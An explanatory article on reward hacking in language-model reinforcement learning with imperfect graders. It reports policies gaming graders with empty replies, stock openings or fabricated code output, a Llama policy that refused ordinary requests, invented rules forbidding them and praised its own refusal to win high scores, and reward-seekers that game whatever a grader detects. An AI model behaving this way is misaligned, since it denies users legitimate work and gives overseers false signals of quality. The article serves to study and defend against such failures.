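Because of a blind spot, the policy learns to stop giving right answers. It can also learn a new way of being wrong if the grader accepts some kind of wrong answer that the policy can give to almost any question. This kind of false positive is an exploitable error, and it can lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the true reward (what an error-free grader would give) stalls or falls.

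### How a mistake becomes a habit

The policy can find a weakness in the grader by chance. It picks its words partly at random, so it occasionally produces something odd, such as an empty answer or one that stops after an opening sentence promising an explanation. If the grader accepts that answer, the update makes the policy more likely to produce it again, which gives the grader more chances to accept it.

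The risk is greatest when the pattern that triggers the grader's mistakes doesn't depend on the question. Yue and Vance found that policies memorised accepted wrong answers to the training questions but rarely carried the error over to new ones. A wrong answer such as "Sydney" fits only a few questions, but a stock opening can be used in any answer, so each time the grader accepts an answer that has one, training reinforces the same few words. Needless length can spread in the same way, for example when VeriScore gives credit for true but irrelevant claims.

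### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run that failed in this way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions collected from the web, and Qwen2.5-72B graded each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 word fragments, and it drifted far from the frozen starting copy despite a penalty for doing so. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of its replies consisted only of the same stock opening. The grader accepted about 90% of the replies.

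The same model, with a different prompt, had accepted none of the 80 wrong answers in Yang and colleagues' check. Those were ordinary wrong answers, so the check could not show how the grader would treat a reply with no answer.

Zhao and colleagues then tested other graders with ten replies that contained no answer. Each was a stock opening, a punctuation mark or a blank space. The graders saw the question and the reference answer for about 18,000 questions from five test sets, one of which covers many subjects and includes factual questions. The table shows how often five of the graders accepted the empty replies, next to their agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers:

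| Grader | Agreement with people (kappa) | Accepted, all sets (%) | Accepted, many-subject set (%) | Worst reply and set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B trained as a grader | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8 | 51.4 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6 | 66.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 31.0 |

A grader's agreement with people was a poor predictor of how often it accepted empty replies. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did but accepted more than four times as many empty replies. It also accepted far more of them than the seven-billion-parameter model from the same family.

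Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, not with the policy's reply. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation. On a set of broader reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the graders to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the larger Qwen model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller one.

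Chance also affects whether a policy develops such a habit. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which researchers repeated a mathematics run ten times with different random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the habit formed within about 170 steps.

### A more accurate grader that the policy exploited

A grader that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers does not always train a better policy. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. They first graded answers with a rule-based program that almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of right ones. They then added a small language model to review the program's rejections, as in TinyV. They tested two versions of this reviewer, an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and the same model after further training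 as a grader.

| Reviewer of rejected answers | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Policy's best average score | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 | No |
| Ordinary model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 | No |
| Model trained to grade | 73% | 62% | 55.6 | Yes, from about step 450 |

The first two percentages come from a separate test on answers the program had rejected. The policy's score is its average on six mathematics tests.

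To monitor the runs, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. With the trained reviewer, the reward jumped after about 450 steps, and GPT-4o's scores later fell steeply. The policy had begun to reply with a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. Huang and colleagues also found reward hacking when training on general science questions.

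The ordinary reviewer could also be fooled. In a test with planted nonsense, it accepted 24% of replies made of empty symbols, compared with 30% for the trained reviewer. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the ordinary reviewer.

The prompt may explain part of the difference between the two reviewers. Huang and colleagues showed the question to the graders trained for the task but not to the general-purpose models, and Zhao and colleagues had found that showing the question makes false acceptances more common. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of the empty-symbol replies in Huang and colleagues' test. A false positive rate therefore applies to a model and its prompt together, and changing either one can create or remove a weakness.

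Graders that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning did better. One of them, with three billion parameters, accepted about 1% or less of most kinds of planted nonsense. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

### Why some errors stall training and others ruin it

Real graders have many weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell what effect each one has. Egashira and colleagues added one known error at a time to an exact checker of decimal sums. Wrongly rejecting answers in English mostly delayed learning, but accepting wrong answers when a trigger was present had more lasting effects.

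In two of these experiments, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy after training was 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with the exact checker.

With "Certainly", the policy put the word before mostly correct working. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, so GRPO-style training had no differences in reward to learn from and progress stopped. With "python", training reinforced a whole way of answering along with the word, and the policy began to write computer code. It had no way to run the code, so it made up the output.

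A few opening words can change how a model answers factual questions too. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen model that reasons at length and began its reasoning with the first few word fragments of another model's direct answer. Its replies to SimpleQA questions became 29% shorter on average, and accuracy rose from 18.9% to 20.7% without any training. This opening helped, but training with a grader that happened to favour a particular opening could also lead the model to answer in a worse way.

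Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted near misses. By about step 50, the policy had learned to get close enough that the checker accepted almost every wrong answer, and accuracy levelled off below the normal result. The wide ranges in SimpleQA Verified could have a similar effect in factual training.

A grader's error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. Some triggers that were rare at first still led to collapse. Accepting near misses unevenly around the true value could also cause collapse, perhaps because it rewards the policy for shifting its answers consistently in one direction. Accepting them evenly was a larger error but led only to a plateau. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy followed how often the policy used the trigger before training, multiplied by the advantage that answers with the trigger received. When the trigger worked only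 half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

### Predicting which weakness the policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use a similar product to make predictions before training. They call it exposure:

exposure = rate at which the policy produces a pattern × rate at which the grader accepts it

The expected number of accepted answers that use a given pattern in a training step is the fraction of the policy's answers that use the pattern, times the fraction of those that the grader accepts, times the number of answers in the step. If the policy uses a pattern in 2% of its answers and the grader accepts 60% of those, a step with 256 answers will contain about three accepted answers with the pattern on average.

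Lyu and colleagues examined 14 patterns, including empty answers, gibberish and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. They measured how often the grader accepted each pattern by submitting it as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. They measured how often the policy produced each pattern by sampling 4,000 answers from it for each set of problems.

The researchers had to plant the patterns first because their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced one in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Even a grader that accepted all 19 would have accepted fewer than 0.03 per step. In three runs without planted patterns, the policy did not learn to exploit any of the grader's mistakes in 300 steps. The researchers therefore first trained the policy on 2,000 examples, about a quarter of which contained the patterns, while the rest were the policy's own correct answers. They trained three versions of the policy,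 and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third.

The main experiment had 36 runs and used seven graders that all saw the reference answer. The policy exploited a grader in 12 of these runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false positive rate in 6 and the highest production rate in 2. In five of the 12, that pattern had neither the highest false positive rate nor the highest production rate.

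The false positive rate alone was still informative. In 24 of the runs, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. Exposure was most useful for identifying which pattern came first when the grader accepted several.

Because a quarter of the examples is an unrealistic amount, Lyu and colleagues ran six more experiments with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of its two components and recorded their predictions in advance. All six predictions were right. Two of these runs, both with the same grader, show why neither component is enough:

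| Run | Pattern | Policy produces it | Grader accepts it | Accepted per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
| A | Empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | Empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure also helped predict when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern that started below 1.9 accepted answers per step. Under the fitted formula, exploitation starts at about step 138 for a pattern with two accepted answers per step and step 67 for one with four. In the six later runs, exploitation began somewhat earlier than the formula's central estimate but within the predicted range.

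These results help explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited only one of the two reviewers. Lyu and colleagues tested both with the same starting policies. The reviewer trained to grade accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and a stock opening on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the ordinary reviewer. On hard problems, the policy exploited the trained reviewer in all three runs and the ordinary reviewer in only one. The trained reviewer was again more accurate on ordinary answers. It was also again the only one given the question, so the effect of the prompt remains unclear.

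### Why only hard questions led to exploitation

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred in runs on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts, rather than on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The graders accepted the patterns 14.7% of the time on both hard and easy problems, so they did not cause the difference.

The difference comes from the way GRPO compares answers. Let f be the rate at which the grader accepts the pattern, and q the rate at which it accepts the policy's answers overall. In a large group, the average advantage of an answer with the pattern is

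(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Suppose f is 0.6. On hard problems, where q might be 0.2, the pattern's average advantage is +1.0 and it becomes more common. On easy problems, where q might be 0.64, the average advantage is about −0.08 and the pattern slowly disappears, because honest attempts receive more reward. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, though the two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, which may have contributed to the result.

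If the same holds for factual training, obscure questions carry the most risk. A reward for "I don't know" could reduce that risk. With Yue and Vance's reward of 0.5, a pattern would earn more than abstaining only if the grader accepted it more than half the time. Lyu and colleagues did not include abstention in their experiments.

### What exposure leaves out

Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but another can replace it. Once most answers in a group use the first pattern, only a pattern that the grader accepts even more often can still spread. A second pattern replaced the first in three of the six runs with two planted patterns. Blocking a pattern only partly helps. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs and blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited, it began exploiting a different one only 10 to 20 steps later than in the original runs.

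Some newer graders have fewer of these weaknesses. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one symbol on 85% of the problems but no other pattern on more than about 3%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5%, so the researchers did not train against it.

The experiments covered one small policy, problems with whole-number answers and patterns that researchers already knew about. Because the patterns were planted, the experiments show what happens after a policy has learned one, but not how it learns one. Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues describe runs in which policies found their patterns on their own. Policies can also pick them up by accident from training data. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of six models trained on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

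### Graders that reason, and a checker that failed too

A developer can look for reward hacking by having a stronger model regrade the policy's answers, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the policy's answers fooled the stronger model as well.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the checker. It scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models as graders to predict its scores. Some graders gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The graders then supplied the rewards for three policies with four to eight billion parameters, while the checker scored the policies' answers to new instructions.

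With the graders that did not reason, most policies eventually earned the maximum reward while the checker's scores fell. This happened with graders of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although larger ones delayed it. A drift penalty did not prevent it, and neither did giving the largest grader a rubric that the checker wrote for each instruction.

The graders that reasoned seemed to solve the problem, because the checker's scores rose along with the reward, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama policy trained this way and found that the scores had risen because the policy refused the user's request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected, including one where the user had only asked for an essay about good habits.

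The checker's prompt already warned against manipulative answers, and more specific warnings did not help. The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which a different model, GPT-4.1, compares answers. On creative writing, it scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. The other two policies did worse there.

Agreement with the checker did not predict which graders would fail visibly. The 14-billion-parameter grader that gave immediate scores agreed with the checker slightly better than the four-billion-parameter reasoning grader did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). It mattered more whether the grader had learned from the checker's written reasoning. Reasoning graders that had not learned from it led to ordinary reward hacking, which the checker could detect. A grader that imitates the checker's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses,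 so the same answers could fool both. A different kind of checker, such as a person or an answer key, would be less likely to share those weaknesses.

These instructions had no reference answers, and many had no single correct response. If the question were about the capital of Australia and the grader compared each answer with "Canberra", a refusal would be much less likely to pass as correct. But the result matters for open-ended factual answers, where a second model is often the only practical check.

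### Evidence from factual and specialist answers

Direct evidence from factual training is limited. Yue and Vance's lenient graders encouraged policies to guess, which raised both the reward and the number of wrong answers. The policies did not settle on meaningless replies, perhaps because they could write only a few words and earn 0.5 for "I don't know". Wen and colleagues' reading model learned to invent evidence for wrong options, but its reward came from models of human preferences.

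Graders without a reference answer may become less reliable as the policy improves, even if the policy never finds a pattern to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such a grader accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% of those from strong ones, probably because strong models' wrong answers are more plausible. The study compared existing models, so it does not show that training one policy has the same effect.

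Gupta and Joshi report a study of medical questions that tracked the grader's errors through training. The grader applied a rubric, and a panel of stronger models checked its verdicts. As training went on, the grader credited the policy with meeting more of the criteria, but the share of this new credit that was undeserved grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, the share did not grow. Even so, judges that did not see the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78% of the questions. Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly cannot account for what the rubric leaves out.

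In another study they describe, researchers gave rubric graders known biases. Policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and tended to take longer to exploit those less related to the task. A factual grader's bias toward detail or a confident tone is closely related to the task, so a policy might exploit it early. But other biases may take longer, so finding no reward hacking in a 120-step run, the length of Yue and Vance's, is only weak evidence that a longer run would be safe.

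### Effects beyond the training questions

Training on faulty rewards can damage abilities that the grader never scored. Gupta and Joshi report a case in mathematics where grading errors went uncorrected and a three-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

More generally, a model could learn to pursue the grader's approval as a goal in itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines a reward-seeker as a model that acts on its beliefs about what will earn reward, even against its developers' wishes. On factual questions, such a model would answer truthfully when it expected the grader to catch errors, and otherwise give answers that merely looked correct.

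None of the habits described above requires the policy to represent the grader. A policy that repeats a stock opening may have no such representation, because the update raises the probability of rewarded words whatever the policy believes. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy is less clear, since its notes made sense only as messages to whoever was scoring the answer, but reinforcing accepted text could produce those notes too. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its answers change.

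The distinction matters most after training, when there may be no grader. A habit would probably persist in situations that resemble the training questions. A reward-seeker's behaviour would be harder to predict, because the approval it had pursued would no longer be defined. A reward-seeker could also be wrong about whether a grader is present or what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites analyses of current models' written reasoning that suggest such mistakes already happen.

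The same paper argues that reward-seeking could make further safety training less effective. The usual response to bad behaviour is to penalise it, but a penalty from a grader could simply teach a reward-seeker which behaviour that grader detects.

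## Checking and correcting the grader

A training team can measure its grader's mistakes before training, try to limit their effect during training, and check the finished model with people or a different grader. Most of these remedies deal with one kind of error, and researchers have tested most of them on mathematics.

### Measuring both error rates

The first step is for people to label a sample of the policy's answers as right or wrong. The grader's verdicts on the wrong answers give the false positive rate, and its verdicts on the right ones give the false negative rate. If the error rate is r and the team wants to know it to within a margin m, it needs about

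n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m²

answers, where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Measuring a false positive rate of 5% to within two points therefore takes 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 wrong answers. If the policy is right 80% of the time, people have to label about 2,280 answers to find that many wrong ones. At 30 seconds each, that is 19 hours of work. A margin of one point would take four times as long.

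The formula assumes the answers are independent, so the sample should contain only one answer per question. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics study in which a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, 456 answers in groups of eight provide about as much information as 97 independent ones.

The two average rates can miss a kind of question that the grader judges badly, so the team should also count rejections by kind of question. It can look for exploitable errors by measuring how often the policy produces each suspicious pattern and how often the grader accepts it. If the labelling reveals false reference answers, the team has to correct them. In the mathematics research that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, only rechecking the labels fixed this problem.

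### Correcting a measured pass rate

Once a team knows both error rates, it can estimate how many answers are really right from the share that the grader accepts. If the true share is θ, the grader accepts a share FP + Jθ of all answers, by the same calculation as for an answer's average reward. Therefore

θ = (observed pass rate − FP) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a way to allocate the labelled examples to narrow the margin of error.

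Suppose a grader accepts 60% of answers, with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 15%. J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.80, so the corrected pass rate is (0.60 − 0.05)/0.80, or about 69%. If the false positive rate could be from 3% to 7%, the estimate ranges only from 68% to 70%. The same uncertainty matters much more on hard questions. If the grader accepts 10% of answers, the estimate is about 6% but could be from 4% to 9%.

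The correction also becomes unstable when J is small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). A one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes an error of 1.25 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.8, and 5 points when J is 0.2. Even a precise correction only improves the measurement and doesn't change the grader's individual verdicts or the rewards.

### Better instructions or a better grader

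If the grader makes too many mistakes, the easiest thing to change is its instructions. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several such changes with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. The models scored school essays and judged whether answers had followed instructions. The researchers compared the models' scores with people's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank everything in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

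Asking about each criterion separately made the largest difference. When the models answered all the yes-or-no questions about a response in one request, they leaned heavily towards "yes", and their agreement with people was only about 0.17. When each question had its own request, agreement rose to 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for Llama. Separate requests cost more, but a grader that checks many claims in one request could have the same problem.

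Adding examples and background information to the essay criteria improved GPT-4o's agreement with people in every case, for example from 0.45 to 0.55 on word choice in one set of essays. The same change lowered Llama's agreement from 0.55 to 0.51, so a team has to test new wording on the grader it will use. Breaking an overall score into separate criteria did not reliably help either model.

These tasks require more judgement than fact-checking, and Huynh and colleagues did not use the graders in training. Closer agreement with people on ordinary answers also gives little protection against exploitation, since some graders with high agreement still accepted most empty replies.

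The team can also switch to a more accurate grader or add a second one. TinyV, the small model that Xu and colleagues trained to review a program's rejections, corrects only false negatives. A more accurate grader can improve the policy only slightly. Gupta and Joshi describe a trained checker that was far more accurate than a standard mathematics program, yet using it for the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. But in the study where graders with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse, graders with at least 92% accuracy improved it.

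### Correcting the reward for known error rates

The measured error rates can also go into the reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses

corrected reward = (reward − FP) / J

With the rates in the earlier example, an accepted answer earns about 1.19 and a rejected one about −0.06. On average, right answers then earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, as they would with a perfect grader. But a wrong answer that the grader accepts still earns 1.19, because the formula does not identify which verdicts are mistaken.

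Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because shifting and scaling all the rewards leaves its advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore mostly used Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, they also replaced the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without grading errors.

To measure the error rates, they set aside about 1,494 of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They changed the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. One grader accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of the right ones, and the other accepted 2.0% and rejected 39.2%. The policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers, in which case these false positive rates are too low. The table shows the accuracy of policies trained with Dr. GRPO, in percent:

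| Policy | J of the grader | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.46 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.59 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.46 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | 52.5 | 59.2 |

The corrected runs did better in all four cases, but the reason is uncertain. When every question has the same error rates, the correction multiplies each advantage in Dr. GRPO by 1/J. This gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the frozen starting copy, which might help even without grading errors. In a test with artificial errors, the corrected Llama policy reached 71.0%, higher than the 65.7% it reached with no errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but the extra weight on the reward could also explain this result.

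Accuracy also seems to vary a lot between runs. With ordinary GRPO, correcting only the rewards should make almost no difference, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one grader and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The full correction gained less than three points with either grader, which is smaller than that 3.7-point drop.

If "I don't know" receives a fixed reward of 0.5, the correction would also return the threshold for answering to 0.5. El Mansouri and colleagues did not test this, because they did not reward their policies for abstaining.

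Gupta and Joshi also describe work by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), who compared a correction that needs both error rates with one that needs only the false negative rate. The second can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of a checking program's rejections to a small language model. When the program's rejections depended on the answer's format, doing this raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

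Both methods assume that the grader has one fixed chance of misjudging any right answer and another of misjudging any wrong one. A blind spot breaks this assumption because the grader then misjudges some kinds of answers more often than others. The second correction failed when Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes as reference answers, even though they supplied the true error rates. There is no evidence for either method from a training run in which the policy could exploit the grader.

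### Training the grader on its failures

A team that knows which replies fool its grader can train the grader to reject them. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) did this in *AdvJudge-Zero* with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They collected short replies that graders wrongly accepted and built 10,000 training examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, and the other half were wrong answers, including the collected replies both alone and inside plausible solutions. The training took fairly little compute because it went through the examples once and changed only a small add-on module.

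They then trained a half-billion-parameter policy on 500 mathematics problems, with ten runs for each version of the grader. The runs with the original grader are the ten repeated runs described earlier, half of which collapsed. Both versions saw the reference answer. Each run produced 8,000 answers:

| | Original grader | Hardened grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted per run (average) | 655 | 42 |
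| Accepted answers that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Policy's approximate accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Runs with at least 200 wrong answers accepted | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs that ended in very short answers | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A few very bad runs raise the original grader's average. Gupta and Joshi report medians of 168 for the original grader and 40 for the hardened one. On a second set of problems, three of ten runs went wrong with the original grader and none with the hardened one. The collected replies did not include empty answers, but hardening still reduced the number of empty answers the grader accepted across both sets from 11,594 to 74.

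Whether hardening helps can depend on the training examples. Training another grader on ten replies that covered nine kinds of failure reduced its acceptance of unfamiliar failures from 30% to 4%. When Li and colleagues used 50 replies, most of them from two kinds, acceptance rose to almost 100%. Each result comes from training the grader once, but a team needs to test a hardened grader on failures it has not seen. New searches also found replies that the hardened graders accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

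These training runs covered only mathematics and mostly used one very small policy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained a grader to reject empty replies but did not use it to train a policy, so there is even less evidence for that grader.

### Steering the policy away from exploits

Hardening a grader requires examples of what fools it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the policy learns, which could also help against unknown weaknesses. In one experiment, a half-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained on school mathematics learned to exploit a 1.5-billion-parameter grader, even though the grader was given the correct answer. The true reward collapsed, so this access is not enough to make a small grader safe.

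When the exploitation began, the gradient became much larger. The gradient describes how the average reward changes when the policy's parameters change slightly, so a large one means that small changes have large effects. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often lie on narrow peaks. For example, a wrong answer might earn a high reward only when it has one particular format. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

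average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and calculates the gradient again. The main cost is this second calculation at every update.

With the penalty, the policy did not exploit the grader and ended with a higher true reward. The method also worked better than a drift penalty across the researchers' experiments. Replacing the frozen starting copy at intervals, as DeepSeek-AI had done, produced the same effect in a weaker form.

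Ackermann and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that answers can vary continuously, but text cannot. They also do not show that the method avoids broad regions where the reward is wrong. A grader that accepts almost any reply with a confident opening might create such a region, because the policy could vary the rest of the reply and still get the reward. Their tests with a language-model grader used only mathematics.

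### Measuring the grader again during training

The grader's error rates measured at the start of training can become outdated as the policy's answers change. Using them later assumes that the grader makes mistakes as often on the new answers as on the old ones.

Suppose a policy is right 50% of the time before and after training, but training gives it a style that raises the grader's false positive rate from 5% to 30%. If the false negative rate stays at 15%, the share of accepted answers rises from 45% to 57.5%. Correcting the second figure with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of about 66%, an apparent improvement of 16 points.

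The clearest evidence of such drift comes from training without an answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite a run that rewarded the policy for matching its own majority answers. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi regard drift as a hypothesis for graders that see a reference answer. Yang and colleagues ran a small check of such a grader and found no sign that it became less accurate.

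Repeating the full measurement throughout training would take a long time, but reading 50 accepted answers takes less than half an hour. Such a sample is large enough to reveal a habit as common as the stock opening that spread to 94% of one policy's replies, though it could easily miss a rare one.

The team could also use a reliable checker for some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic experiments. When they used an exact checker at every tenth step, policies that would have stalled kept improving, though slowly. To prevent collapse, they needed it at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the pattern that triggered the faulty checker. In a run the size of Yue and Vance's, using people as the checker at every second step would require about 15,000 human verdicts.

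### Using several graders

A majority vote can correct a grader's mistakes if the other graders do not share them. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine leading models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one text establishes another, contradicts it or does neither, a task similar to checking a citation. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items.

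The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two graders. Here φ was 0.391, so nine graders were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. However many similar graders a team added, it could not get above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine graders was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the graders had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On two related datasets, the best grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a team needs labelled answers to identify the best grader. Even when all nine graders agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

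Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with the best model from each family was worth only 1.9 votes. Asking the graders to reason in writing made their errors more alike. Yue and Vance's five-grader vote did not remove the blind spot about former capitals either.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous texts, because people often disagreed about those items too. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli did not test graders that could see a reference answer.

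Researchers disagree about whether a better way of combining the graders' verdicts would help. Kohli tried weighting the graders by their accuracy and estimating their error patterns from the votes. The best stable result closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent graders would achieve. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) report reducing error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. Their method separates the quality of an answer from influences that affect several graders at once, such as a preference for long answers.

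These figures use different scales. Kohli's 11% corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, a 7% reduction in error. CARE's best result is still much better, but Kohli did not test CARE, and the benchmarks differed. CARE normally assumes that the strongest influence the graders share is the quality of the answer. If most graders make the same factual error, CARE could count agreement with that error as quality. A small set of human-rated answers can help prevent this.

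Neither study used a panel in training, where nine graders would cost several times as much as one. Using a panel to choose which answers people should check would be cheaper. When Kohli's graders disagreed, their majority verdict was right only 63% of the time, compared with 91% when they were unanimous.

### The final evaluation

The grader that supplied the rewards should not be the only one used to evaluate the finished model, because the model may have learned to exploit it. Even if it hasn't, some of the gains may be specific to that grader. Tamo and colleagues' gains, for example, shrank when they switched to a different entailment model.

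Kohli's results suggest that a model from another company may make many of the same mistakes as the grader. Liu and colleagues' policy fooled both its training grader and a stronger checker. An answer key or informed human reviewers would provide a more independent test. Reviewers need the evidence and more time to read it than the three minutes Wen and colleagues' readers had.

The number of answers to review depends on the size of the change the team wants to detect. By the same sample-size formula, measuring an accuracy of 80% to within three points takes about 683 answers. The reviewers should also see questions that the policy declined to answer, because accuracy on answered questions can rise when the policy declines more often.

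### No single remedy and a reporting protocol

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven studies had tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

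Fixing one error can also make another worse. Yue and Vance's stricter threshold reduced false positives but created a blind spot.

Gupta and Joshi propose that future studies report the following:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Its name and version, how the software extracts answers, how finely it judges them, and which grader the final evaluation used |
| Grading errors | Both error rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random; results of deliberate attempts to fool the grader; how often its output is unusable |
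| Training | A trusted measure of true reward beside the training reward; the final model as well as the best one; variation between runs; success in one attempt and in several |
| Evaluation | More than one family of models; comparison runs that reward random answers or correct formatting; questions newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | How many of the rewards were correct, as well as how many of the substitute answers |
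| Data | Checks of the reference answers; filtering of any training examples written by another model; the grader's verdicts and the code |

Some Qwen models improved even when trained with random rewards, so comparing against a run with random rewards would show how much of an improvement came from the grader.

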